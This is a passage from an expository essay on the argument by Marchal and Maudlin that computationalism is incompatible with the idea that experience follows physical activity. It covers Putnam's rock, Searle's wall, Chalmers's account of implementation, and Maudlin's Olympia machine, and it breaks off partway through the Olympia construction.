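# Computationalism and psychophysical parallelism: the argument that they are incompatible, and what it means for digital minds

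## The two theses: mind as computation, and experience in step with physical activity

Computationalism is the thesis that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation. In its most ambitious form it extends to conscious experience, so that anything that carries out the right steps feels the toothache, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. A second thesis, which brain scientists mostly take for granted, is that a person's experience at a given moment depends on what the brain is physically doing at that moment. Many people hold both, but in the late 1980s Bruno Marchal, a Belgian researcher in logic and computer science, and Tim Maudlin, an American philosopher, independently argued that the two are incompatible. Maudlin kept the link between experience and physical activity and concluded that computationalism is false, while Marchal kept computationalism and gave up the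 link. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) describes this as each of them refuting what the other had assumed.

The dispute matters to anyone who expects a digital copy of a brain, or some other program, to have experiences. That expectation normally relies on both theses, because it assumes that the program supplies the right computation and that running the hardware brings about the experience.

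### Turing machines and machine tables

Maudlin's argument needs an exact notion of computation, and he takes the one that the mathematician Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine is an abstract device. It has a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite stock of internal states. Everything it does follows from its *machine table*. Each line of the table, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* lays it out, holds five items: the current state, the symbol under the head, the symbol to write there, the direction in which to move, and the next state. Two lines are enough for a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes:

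| Current state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | right | A |
| A | blank | stroke | right | stop |

If the machine starts in state A at the left end of three strokes, it moves over them one by one, reaches a blank square, writes a fourth stroke and stops. On an empty tape, it writes a single stroke and stops after one step, adding one to zero without using the first line of the table.

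That unused line is still part of the machine's table. If there had been a stroke under the head, the machine would have moved to the next square. A cruder device that stamps one stroke on whatever square lies under it and then stops would behave the same way on the empty tape, but only the first is an adding machine. A machine table consists of *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what a system would have done if its input or state had been different. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, describes the table as a record of how a machine's states connect "subjunctively" with one another and with input and output. Two systems run the same program when their tables match.

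Turing also described a *universal* machine, which reads a coded description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then behaves as that machine would. This idea underlies the programmable computer, and it is one reason the same computation can run on very different hardware. A machine's table lists states and symbols but no materials. Maudlin requires only that a physical system have enough distinguishable states, some way of reading and changing the tape, and enough structure to make the counterfactuals true. What else a system needs in order to *implement* a computation, that is, to actually perform it, is disputed.

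### Three claims that share a name

People use the word "computationalism" for at least three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The most modest version of computationalism is the methodological claim that scientists who study the mind should build computational models of it. They have built many, including production systems and artificial neural networks. A production system is a collection of rules, often thousands, of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Production systems do well at simulating how people solve problems in logic and mathematics, while neural networks do better with perception and movement. Someone can value these models without believing that the brain computes anything, just as meteorologists model storms on computers without believing that storms are computers.

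A bolder claim is that cognition *is* computation. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that neurons work like logic gates, and Allen Newell later held that being a physical symbol system, in effect a physical computer, is both necessary and sufficient for thinking. Part of the view's attraction is that it explains how thoughts can cause anything: a thought has a form, as source code does, and has its effects because of that form. Supporters disagree about how far the claim extends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists exclude the emotions and others exclude the senses and movement. Jerry Fodor, who did more than most to make the view influential, came to believe that it fits perception and other peripheral processes but not central reasoning.

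The claim that concerns Marchal and Maudlin is that computation fixes conscious experience. Maudlin uses "consciousness" to mean subjective states, such as what it is like to have a tickle or a pain, or to ponder the fact that ice is made of water. In one of his examples, a molecule-for-molecule replica of his brain has just sprung into existence. On some theories of meaning, the replica cannot have thoughts about water because it has never had any contact with water, but Maudlin supposes that its experience would be the same as his. A good account of thinking might therefore leave experience unexplained, and someone could accept that a chess program reasons but deny that it feels anything.

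The claim about experience has current defenders. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, works from the hypothesis that consciousness depends on how a system functions and belongs to computing systems capable of "second-order perception", roughly the ability to perceive one's own perceiving. He calls consciousness "substrate-free", meaning that the material makes no difference. He plans to look for its beginnings in networks of communicating neural models, though his proposal is so far a research programme. A proposal of this kind narrows down which computations are conscious, but Maudlin's argument still applies to it, because the argument supposes that some program is the right one and does not depend on which.

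Maudlin also separates the capacity for consciousness from its exercise. A machine with a suitable table has the capacity, but it is conscious only while it runs the program on a suitable tape. According to the computationalist, if somebody has had a toothache for five minutes, then there is a program, a tape and a series of steps that would give any machine going through them a toothache for as long as the run lasts. Maudlin adds that anything conscious must be performing some nontrivial computation. He argues that this requirement, the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness, and the link to physical activity cannot all be true. Marchal starts from a more personal version of computationalism, the bet that one could survive with a digital brain copied in fine enough detail.

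### Computationalism as one kind of functionalism

Functionalism, the broader view that minds depend on how a system is organised, has been linked to computationalism from the start. Philosophers usually trace computationalism to a 1960 paper by Hilary Putnam, in which he used the notion of a Turing machine to defend functionalism but did not assert that the mind is one.

Maudlin introduces functionalism as an alternative to behaviourism. If the relations between input and output settled everything about a mind, it would not matter how a brain gets from one to the other. Functionalists think it does matter, so they study the organisation in between. But "organisation" has no fixed level. The brain has a chemical organisation too, and if everything about the mind depends on the physical, some sufficiently detailed description of the brain must give sufficient conditions for consciousness.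 A functionalism that allows any level of description could therefore hardly be false. Computationalists make a riskier claim than other functionalists because they specify that the relevant organisation is the one the machine table describes.

Fodor's example of a valve lifter shows how abstract that level is. A valve lifter is anything that lifts the valves in an engine. It can have many shapes and be made of many materials, but it has to deliver enough energy to lift a valve, which a weak photon could not do. Most functional descriptions include some physical job like this, but a machine table does not. Any set of distinguishable states will do, provided that they follow one another in the right way and would have done so from other starting points.

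An argument against computationalism therefore leaves much of functionalism intact. A functionalist might hold that experience needs a certain pattern of physical causes, or a certain flow of energy, and still accept Maudlin's conclusion. That conclusion also would not restrict minds to biological organisms. Maudlin says that minds could still exist in almost any material if they were defined at some levels of description less abstract than the computational one, and he gives no weight to the intuition that windmills and old beer cans could not be conscious.

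### Parallelism from Leibniz to von Neumann

In Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's version of psychophysical parallelism, every mental event has a bodily counterpart, but mind and body do not act on each other. He compared them to two clocks that always agree, and held that God had arranged the agreement in advance. According to EBSCO, the doctrine gained ground in the nineteenth century through Gustav Theodor Fechner, who founded psychophysics, the measurement of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. Fechner had less need of God to explain the agreement, because he took the mental and the physical to be two sides of one reality. In *Materialism Criticized*, Karl Popper defines parallelism to include both versions, as the view that mental processes run parallel with certain physical ones, perhaps because they are the inside and outside views of some unknown third thing.

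John von Neumann used the phrase differently in his 1932 book on the mathematical foundations of quantum mechanics. Suppose a physicist measures a temperature. She can end her description at the thermometer reading, or continue it through the light that reaches her eye, the retina, the optic nerve and the changes in her brain. At some point she has to add that somebody perceives the result. Von Neumann's principle of psychophysical parallelism requires that we be able to describe this perception as if it took place in the physical world, by assigning a physical process to each of its parts. The line between the observer and the thing observed can then fall at many points along the chain. He relied on this correspondence between perception and physical processes but left open how it comes about.

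The form of parallelism that conflicts with computationalism is the assumption that the physical activity of a brain or machine at a given time fixes the experience that occurs at that time. It assumes less than Leibniz's version and is more definite than von Neumann's. It leaves open whether minds act on bodies, so a materialist can accept it as readily as a dualist. The same activity always comes with the same experience, though several kinds of activity might come with that experience.

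Neither Maudlin's paper nor Marchal's later statement of the argument uses the term "psychophysical parallelism". Maudlin writes of the "supervenience thesis", and Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, rejects what he calls the physical "supervenience thesis" of materialist philosophers. But the thesis Marchal rejects is recognisably a form of parallelism, since it pairs a pain felt at a certain place and time with the state of a machine at that same place and time. In *Computation, Physis and Cognition*, the introduction to his 1998 doctoral thesis, Marchal maintains that mechanism, his other word for computationalism, is incompatible with dualism as well as materialism. If he is right, followers of Leibniz can no more accept computationalism than materialists can.

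### Two versions of supervenience

One set of facts *supervenes* on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. *Failure of psychophysical supervenience in Everett's theory*, a paper on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, applies this idea to minds, where it means that a system's mental properties cannot change unless its physical properties change too. Computationalism and parallelism disagree about which physical properties count, a question the definition leaves open.

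Suppose two cars of the same model make the same journey at the same speed, each with a spare tyre in the boot. The spares weigh the same, but one has a slit in it. Neither driver has a puncture. The journeys use the same amount of fuel, make the same noise and take the same time, because all of that supervenes on what the working parts do. But only one driver was ready for a puncture. Readiness therefore does not supervene on the car's activity during the journey, though it does supervene on the car's whole physical state, including idle parts, since the slit is a physical difference.

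The same choice arises for experience. Let P stand for everything physical about a system over some period of time, A for the system's activity during that period, and E for its experience, if any.

- Supervenience on the whole physical state: two systems that are alike in P are alike in E.
- Supervenience on activity: two systems that are alike in A are alike in E, however much their idle parts differ.

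Parallelism in the thin sense is the claim that systems with the same physical activity have the same experience. It is stronger than the claim that systems alike in everything physical have the same experience. It implies the weaker claim, because systems alike in everything physical are also alike in their activity. The reverse does not hold, because experience might depend only on activity, as a car's arrival time does, or also on inactive parts, as the car's readiness for a puncture depends on an unused spare tyre.

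Maudlin begins with the weaker version of supervenience, that physically identical brains have identical experiences, and points out that a computationalist must accept it. A system's physical structure determines which computation it performs, so if the computation determines the experience, the physical structure does too. An argument that computationalism conflicts with supervenience therefore has to use the stronger version, which ties experience to the system's physical activity rather than to its whole physical state.

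The adding machine running on an empty tape shows how that conflict could arise. The parts that would carry out the first line of its table sit idle throughout the run. Disabling them need not change the machine's activity, but it does change the computation, because the machine no longer satisfies its table and has become, in effect, a device that stamps a single stroke. Nobody supposes that adding one to zero feels like anything, so the two theses don't conflict in this case. But if the same could be done with a computation that supposedly amounts to a toothache, computationalism would allow the experience to differ even though the physical activity was the same, which parallelism rules out.

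### Reasons to think that experience follows activity

Maudlin's first reason for the stronger version is that experiences happen at particular times. For example, Sam had a toothache at 12:05, and Sheila spent five minutes wondering about Fermat's last theorem. The natural explanation, which he calls "nearly inescapable", is that each episode depends on physical events happening at the same time.

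This alone doesn't prove what he needs. Suppose Sam also becomes an uncle at 12:05. That event has as exact a time as a toothache does, but it depends on the birth of a sibling's child, not on anything in Sam. So a fact about a person can have a precise time without depending on the person's own activity at that time. To conclude that a toothache depends on Sam's activity, he also needs the premise that a toothache, unlike being an uncle, is wholly present in the person who has it.

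More direct evidence comes from the brain. Stimulating a particular area immediately produces a pain or a visual experience. From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on epileptic patients who were awake, and when he applied a weak current to the visual cortex, they reported flashes and coloured shapes. Maudlin also cites the electroencephalograph, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp and detects patterns that accompany particular kinds of mental activity. He thinks it is a small step from such findings to the conclusion that all experience supervenes on brain activity.

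The findings strongly support the claim that a change in activity can change experience. They cannot be used to distinguish the two versions of supervenience, because any change in activity also changes the whole physical state. A test that could distinguish them would have to disable some neurons that were going to stay silent anyway, keep the brain's activity exactly as it was, and determine whether the experience had changed. Asking the subject would not help, because her answer is a product of that activity and would be the same whether or not her experience had changed.

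The argument therefore depends on a claim about the nature of experience. Maudlin argues that a pain exists only in someone's feeling it, which is a single, unified event. Its physical basis should be unified too, presumably by causal connections. Suppose that somebody places a completely inert object next to a conscious system in pain, with no causal contact between them. It is hard to see how the object could strengthen, disrupt or end the pain without acting on the system. By the same reasoning, such an object could not give experience to a system that had none.

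Maudlin says that this verdict on causally isolated objects is all he needs from the supervenience thesis. The verdict is hard to reject for a stone lying beside a brain, but it is less obvious for an inactive part of the machine that would have become active if the input had been different.

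## When does a physical system perform a computation?

Whether an idle part of a machine can matter to what the machine computes depends on what it takes for a physical system to perform a computation. A machine table contains only abstract states and symbols, while a physical system has voltages, positions and temperatures. On the simplest view, a system performs a computation if we can label its physical states with states from the table so that the labels follow one another in the order the table specifies. Engineers label physical states this way when they treat a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Shagrir (2022) discusses this view as the "simple mapping account" in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. The problem with the account is that it makes it far too easy for a system to count as performing a computation.

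### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam, by then a critic of the functionalism he had helped to found, argued that every ordinary physical object performs every computation of a certain kind. He worked with finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and no tape, and he began with automata that receive no input. The complete table of such an automaton can be very short:

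| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C |
| C | B |
| D | C |

If this automaton starts in A, it moves to B and then alternates between C and B, never reaching D.

Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:04. Putnam held that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks in its surroundings keeps acting on it. Let r1 stand for all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, r2 for those of the second minute, and so on. Since no total state recurs, the four groups do not overlap, and we can label them as we please:

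| Minute | Physical state of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | r1 | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | r2 | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r3 | C |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | r4 | B |

B corresponds to the physical state "being in r2 or r4". During these four minutes the rock went from A to B to C and back to B, and the table allows each of these transitions. According to the simple mapping account, the rock has run the automaton.

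The labelling uses only the fact that the rock's four states were different, so four days of weather would work equally well. We can change the labels to get a different automaton, or divide the four minutes into shorter slices to get a longer run. (Putnam's example had seven one-minute slices and an automaton that alternates between two states.) A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, makes the same point with a list of consecutive integers. If we pair each step of a Turing machine's run with the next integer, the list "implements" the machine, though the pairing only lists the steps.

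If Putnam is right and running a certain automaton is enough for a toothache, then the rock has a toothache, along with every other experience that an automaton without input or output could give it. He made a weaker claim about automata with input and output, since a rock does not respond to questions as a person does. He argued that anything with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, because the organisation between input and output would make no difference.

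Some people object that "being in r2 or r4" isn't a genuine physical state, only two unrelated states under one name. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doesn't rely on this objection. Having a mind is supposed to be an objective matter, so the objection would need an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states, and he doubts that a suitable one exists. He thinks Putnam's argument has a different flaw.

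### Searle's wall

John Searle, a long-standing critic of the idea that programs could be minds, makes a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He says the wall behind him is running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running any program, including any that the brain runs.

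Searle does not prove his claim about the wall. Shagrir reports that Jack Copeland later proved it for machines that store their data in registers, assuming that a register may occupy different parts of the wall at different times. This is a large assumption, because it lets whoever makes the labels decide where the registers were after seeing where the molecules went.

Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation, one that takes account of the causal relations among program states, would probably stop walls from running every program. His deeper objection is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". A heart pumps blood whatever anybody thinks about it, but a voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1. On this view, a laptop computes only relative to an observer, and so would a brain. A computationalist therefore has to show both that walls don't run every program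 and that computing can be a fact about a system rather than a way of looking at it.

### What the system would have done

According to Chalmers, Putnam checks only whether the right label came next on the occasions that actually arose. But to implement a line of a machine table, a system would also have to go on to a state labeled B if it were in a state labeled A, however it got there. Chalmers compares this with the law of gravity. If masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, that would not be a law.

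By this standard, the rock fails even on the lines that were actually used. Its states depend on its surroundings, so if a lorry had driven past at 12:01, the rock might have gone from r1 to a state quite unlike r2. Putnam argued that an omniscient being could work out the rock's next state from its present one. But he assumed that this being also knew how the surroundings would affect the rock over the next minute, and the rock's present state does not contain that information.

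The rock fails more thoroughly on the line for D, because none of its states is labeled D. We could give that label to a state the rock was never in, such as the one it would have had after a night in a freezer, but we have no reason to think that a state labeled C would have followed. The simple mapping account doesn't rule this out, because a rock that was never in D never violated the rule for D. Chalmers says that Putnam has reproduced only a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run. His amended definition adds two requirements. Every state in the table must correspond to some physical state, and for every line of the table, being in a state with the first label must reliably cause the system to enter a state with the second.

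Some critics of Putnam appealed to counterfactuals, asking whether the rock would have failed to enter B if it had not been in A. Putnam replied that the answer depends on a vague comparison between possible situations. Chalmers's condition involves a different kind of counterfactual, which does not require this comparison because it concerns what happens in all, or perhaps nearly all, of the situations in which the system is in A, whether or not they resemble the actual one.

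### The clock and the dial

Chalmers then shows that his own amendment is not enough. Take a device with two parts. One is a clock, which moves reliably from position 1 to position 2, then 3 and so on, whatever its surroundings do. The other is a dial, which stays wherever somebody has set it. Both are easy to come by, and a mark scratched on a rock could serve as the dial. We then label each combination of clock position and dial setting with a state of the four-line automaton:

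| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | C | B |
| **Dial at 2** | D | C | B | C |

Suppose the dial is at 1, so the device goes through A, B, C, B as the rock did. This time the line for D also holds, because if the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the device would have been in D and then gone to C. The label B appears in three places, and C follows each time, provided the clock keeps running after position 4. The device therefore satisfies every line of the table, including the one this run never uses. An automaton with more unused states needs only a dial with more settings, so anything that contains a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no input.

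Counterfactuals alone, then, do not rule out trivial implementations. Chalmers says the problem is that the automata have no input, so each state has exactly one successor. The whole table is just a few chains of states that end in loops, and we should not expect something so simple to specify a mind. He says that a wind-up toy, or a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. The videotape is an example of a *replay*, a process that goes through the recorded steps of an earlier process without working them out afresh. Unlike a person, who might have responded differently if the world had been different, the tape would have shown the same pictures.

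Chalmers argues that someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed still has inputs, provided that we count them further inside the body, for example as stimulation of the visual cortex. Even if the cortex receives no stimulation, the person's state would change in complicated ways if it did. He therefore rejects the conclusion that such a person has no mind.

The trick still works when the automaton takes input, but it needs more than a dial. If the system also has a memory that is in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs so far, we can label each memory state with the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers illustrates the result with two machines. One simply outputs zero, while the other takes a number, checks exhaustively whether it is prime, and outputs zero either way. If we give the simple machine a dial and an input memory, it satisfies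 the definition of implementing the prime-tester, although it never checks whether a number is prime. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive, but he sees no easy way to avoid it as long as each state of an automaton is a single label with no parts.

### States with parts

The state of a real computer has many parts, such as the cells of its memory, and what happens in one cell often depends on what is in others. Chalmers therefore moves to *combinatorial-state automata*. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, each with a value, and the table specifies how the next value of each component depends on the present values of the components and on any input. A Turing machine fits this description if we treat the head and each square of the tape as components.

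To implement a combinatorial-state automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component of the automaton. The labels apply to the states of these regions. The regions must affect one another as the table requires for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

An example with two switches shows how this blocks the trick. Each switch can be on or off, and at every step each takes the position the other had. If the first is on and the second off, at the next step the first is off and the second on. If both are on, both stay on.

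Suppose we try to implement this with a clock in one region and a dial in another. This fails because the dial never moves, so the switch it stands for can never change. Two clocks also fail. Suppose the first clock is at position 3. It will move to position 4 whatever the second clock is doing, and position 4 has only one label, either on or off. But according to the table, the first switch must be on next if the second is on now, and off next if the second is off now. No label for position 4 can satisfy both requirements. The first region therefore has to be physically sensitive to the state of the second, and a device with that sensitivity has some of the causal structure that the table describes.

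The argument depends on the rule that each switch has its own region. If we could read the positions of both switches off the state of the whole device, the four combinations of on and off would just be four labels with no parts, and the clock and dial would again count as performing the computation. Chalmers recognises that the rule may be too strict. For example, a computer with virtual memory may keep the value of one component in different places at different times. He leaves open how far the rule could be loosened.

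A physical system must meet far more conditions to implement a larger automaton. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components that each take one of ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each must lead to the right successor out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet all these conditions is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But this is the chance for a single labelling chosen in advance, and someone defending Searle's wall example can choose from many. The rule about separate regions supports Chalmers's case more than this calculation does, because it limits which labellings are available.

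Chalmers's definition does not exclude one kind of spurious case. If each region stores a complete record of the contents of all the regions at every step, then every region is sensitive to every other, and it is always possible to find labels afterwards that make the system fit the definition. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Nobody could build such a system, but Chalmers still thinks that it would not really be performing the computation, and he concludes that his definition is incomplete. He suggests requiring the same kind of causal mechanism to produce every occurrence of a given transition, but he doesn't work the idea out.

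Other critics, including Matthias Scheutz and Peter Godfrey-Smith, want stricter rules about which physical states may share a label. Shagrir thinks that Chalmers's stronger definition mostly answers Putnam even without such rules. He notes that Putnam's proof does not work for that definition, and he knows of no proof that does. It is still true that every object implements *some* automaton, if only one with a single state. This much weaker claim does not threaten computationalism, because a rock can implement a one-state automaton without implementing anything like a mind.

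### One gate, two computations

Searle's complaint about observers is harder to put to rest. Shagrir describes an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low voltage (0 to 3 volts), a medium one (4 to 6) or a high one (7 to 10). If both inputs are high, the output is high. If both are low, the output is low. Every other combination gives a medium output. To treat the gate as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltages count as 1:

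| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

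If only high voltages count as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If medium voltages also count as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate. Both labellings hold for every possible input, group similar voltages together and stay the same over time, so the device meets Chalmers's conditions under either one.

The ambiguity carries over to larger circuits. Shagrir combines this gate with another of the same general type to make a circuit that adds binary digits under one labelling and is a pair of OR gates under the other. An engineer could continue in this way to build a system that runs a program of any size and, with the same voltages, a different program of comparable size. This falls far short of what Putnam and Searle claimed, because the gate computes only two functions out of many and a system has to be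 specially designed to behave like this.

Philosophers disagree about what the example shows. Shagrir accepts that the gate objectively implements both AND and OR. But he thinks that when we ask what a system is *computing*, we usually mean one of the automata it implements, and that what the voltages represent determines which one. If low and medium voltages both stand for apples and high ones for oranges, the gate is computing AND. *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* rejects the appeal to representation. It argues that we don't need to choose between AND and OR once we have described how the device behaves at every voltage, because that description gives the full causal structure and AND and OR are just two ways of summarising it.

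*Mechanistic* accounts treat a computing system as a mechanism with working parts and a job to do, but the same mechanism can often do more than one job. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, observe that people can use even a conventional AND gate to compute OR. Joe Dewhurst removes the ambiguity by using the actual voltages to identify the computation, but then an electrical AND gate and one that works by water pressure would no longer be computing the same thing. Computationalists who expect a silicon brain to have the same experiences as a living one can hardly accept that. Other mechanists identify the computation by the components the gate is connected to. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal to the function that the device serves in its wider setting.

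Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that no mechanistic account can succeed because the physical facts do not settle which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends or how its states map onto the computation. Somebody has to decide these things. The gate example partly supports them, since nothing in its voltages favours AND over OR. But once somebody has chosen a labelling, the physics determines whether the gate satisfies it. The gate satisfies very few of the possible labellings, so the freedom to choose among several true descriptions does not make every description true.

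This difference matters more for a theory of experience than for engineering. The user of a calculator can decide what its voltages stand for, but whether someone has a toothache doesn't depend on an observer deciding whether 5 volts is a 1. It would therefore be awkward for a computationalist to let users or interpreters determine which computation counts. Chalmers's more natural answer is that the system performs both computations. One computer can run two programs at once, and if each were sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds. On this view, a mind belongs to a physical system together with one of the automata it implements. It is strange that two minds could share every one of their voltages, but this view doesn't make experience depend on an observer or give experience to rocks.

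### Depending on what never happens

Not everyone accepts combinatorial-state automata. Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, points out that cognitive scientists seldom use anything like them. For example, they explain how a desert ant finds its way home by saying that it computes the distance and direction of its nest, which is a mathematical function rather than a list of interacting components. She also thinks that how a system uses a computation helps to show what it is computing. A rock would be useless as a calculator even if some microscopic pattern in it happened to mirror addition, because users couldn't detect the pattern. But she keeps the counterfactual requirement: a system computes a function only if it would produce the right value for every input for which the function is defined, not only for the inputs it happens to receive.

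Suppose the two switches start with one on and the other off. They swap positions at every step, so they are never both on. Now suppose someone adds a latch that would turn both switches off if they were ever on together. The latch never moves during the run, and the switches go through the same positions as before, for the same reasons. But one line of the table is now false. On that line, two switches that are both on stay on, but the latch would turn them off. Like the adding machine with its idle parts disabled, the device now performs only a simpler computation, which alternates between two states.

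A computationalist can say that the latch makes no difference because only the steps that occurred count, but by that standard a rock runs every automaton. The alternative is to accept that what a system computes depends partly on things that never happen. If the computation also fixes the experience, a latch that never moves could in principle determine whether somebody is in pain, and Maudlin designed his imaginary machine Olympia to exploit this. In a footnote, Chalmers grants that Maudlin raises "very interesting questions" about whether blocking a connection in a static part of a system could change its experience. He replies only that such counterfactuals are part of what computational organisation is, and that the argument deserves a full treatment.

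## Maudlin's Olympia: the case for giving up computationalism

Maudlin assumes the counterfactual requirement that rules out Putnam's rock. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that Maudlin's argument therefore does not need rocks to compute anything. Maudlin uses Olympia to examine how the requirement affects a theory of experience, by separating the parts that act on a given run from the parts that would have acted on other runs.

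### Three conditions

Take any type of experience, such as a toothache. Maudlin's three conditions are as follows.

- **Sufficiency:** there is some program, tape and sequence of machine states that gives a toothache to any machine going through them.
- **Necessity:** a physical system can have a toothache only if we can describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience on activity:** the same physical activity over a period gives the same experience, if any.

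Maudlin argues that these form an "inconsistent triad", so at most two can be true. A computationalist cannot give up sufficiency, because sufficiency is the theory itself. Maudlin includes necessity because computation would hardly be essential to having a toothache if something with no interesting computational structure could have one. He doesn't define "nontrivial" exactly, but his argument needs only the clearest case of triviality, a device that produces the same output whatever its input.

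Running the right program might be sufficient for a toothache without being necessary, since there might be other ways to get one. But this would be a much less ambitious theory, because it would identify one source of toothaches without explaining what toothaches depend on in general.

### The laziest machine

The argument needs a special machine, even though the adding machine already has parts that sit idle on some runs. In an ordinary machine, most of the parts that are active on one input would also have responded to a different input. Disabling only the idle parts changes some counterfactuals, but what remains will probably still perform some complicated computation, and the three conditions don't imply that this slightly different computation feels different from the original. To get a contradiction, Maudlin needs the active parts, taken by themselves, to compute nothing of interest,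 so he asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?"

A machine running a program on a tape goes through the right states in the right order, visiting the right squares and changing them as the table requires. Maudlin's construction is meant to show that meeting the requirement on counterfactuals takes almost no further activity, even though it seems to take an enormous amount because every alternative state leads to more alternatives.

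Maudlin first requires that changes of state be real physical events. This rules out treating a rock on a table as a machine whose first state is "sitting there from 12:00 to 12:01" and whose next is "sitting there from 12:01 to 12:02", because the rock would change state without changing physically. Each square of the tape must also be a distinct physical thing whose content depends on its own condition, and the machine's state and the tape's state must each be definable without mentioning the other.

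### Klara and the water troughs

Maudlin's construction begins with Klara, a machine that runs the program in the ordinary way. (The names Klara and Olympia come from E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*.) Klara can be made of anything, and Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system. Only the tape has a prescribed form. It is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling the trough or opening its drain.

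The construction works for any program, so a very small one can serve as an illustration. Suppose that Klara moves along four troughs and replaces each digit with the running parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The machine table has four lines:

| Current state | Digit read | Digit written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 0 | right | even |
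| even | 1 | 1 | right | odd |
| odd | 0 | 1 | right | odd |
| odd | 1 | 0 | right | even |

Klara starts in the even state. If the tape is 1, 0, 1, 1, it reads the first 1, writes 1 and goes into the odd state. It reads 0, writes 1 and stays in the odd state. Then it reads 1, writes 0 and returns to the even state. At the last trough, it reads 1, writes 1 and goes into the odd state again. The tape now holds 1, 1, 0, 1, and Klara has gone through the states even, odd, odd, even, odd.

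This program only moves to the right, but most programs go back and forth. Maudlin therefore rearranges the troughs into the order in which a particular run visits them. Klara gets a map of the new arrangement, so the computation is unaffected. If the run returns to a trough, he adds a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together and count as one square of the tape. Klara may have to do elaborate calculations to find the next trough, but on that run the head moves one place to the right each time.

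### The armature

If the head only moves to the right, a much simpler device can do its job. Maudlin replaces Klara with an armature, a mechanical arm that carries a running hose along the row of troughs. The arm knocks a rod to open the drain of each trough that the run empties, and the hose pours water into each trough that the run fills. At the other troughs, a barrier diverts the water.

On the tape 1, 0, 1, 1, the arm leaves the first trough alone, fills the second, drains the third and leaves the fourth alone. The result is 1, 1, 0, 1, just as it was with Klara. The arm also goes through a series of distinct physical states as it moves from trough to trough. But according to Maudlin, it isn't processing any information, since its movements don't depend on what the troughs contain.

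Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, finds this last claim odd, because the hose does respond to the tape in a way, filling a trough only if it is empty. The parity example partly supports her. Since the arm leaves the first and last troughs as it found them, its output depends on what they held, and it happens to give the right answer for four of the sixteen possible tapes. In a footnote, Maudlin removes this dependence by putting a rod or an unobstructed opening at every trough, so that the arm leaves each one in a fixed condition whatever it held before. The arm then writes 1, 1, 0, 1 on every tape, which is right for exactly one of the sixteen, because no two tapes have the same running parities.

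If this device computes anything, it computes a constant function, so by the necessity condition it has no experience. A computationalist can readily accept this, since the arm plainly isn't running Klara's program.

### Floats, latches and frozen copies

To turn the arm into a machine that does run the program, Maudlin adds parts that would take over if the tape were different. Each trough gets a float, and a latch holds it at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The latch opens as the arm arrives, before the arm does anything to the water. The floats all stay still on the expected tape, but on any other tape, the float in the first trough with unexpected contents will rise or fall.

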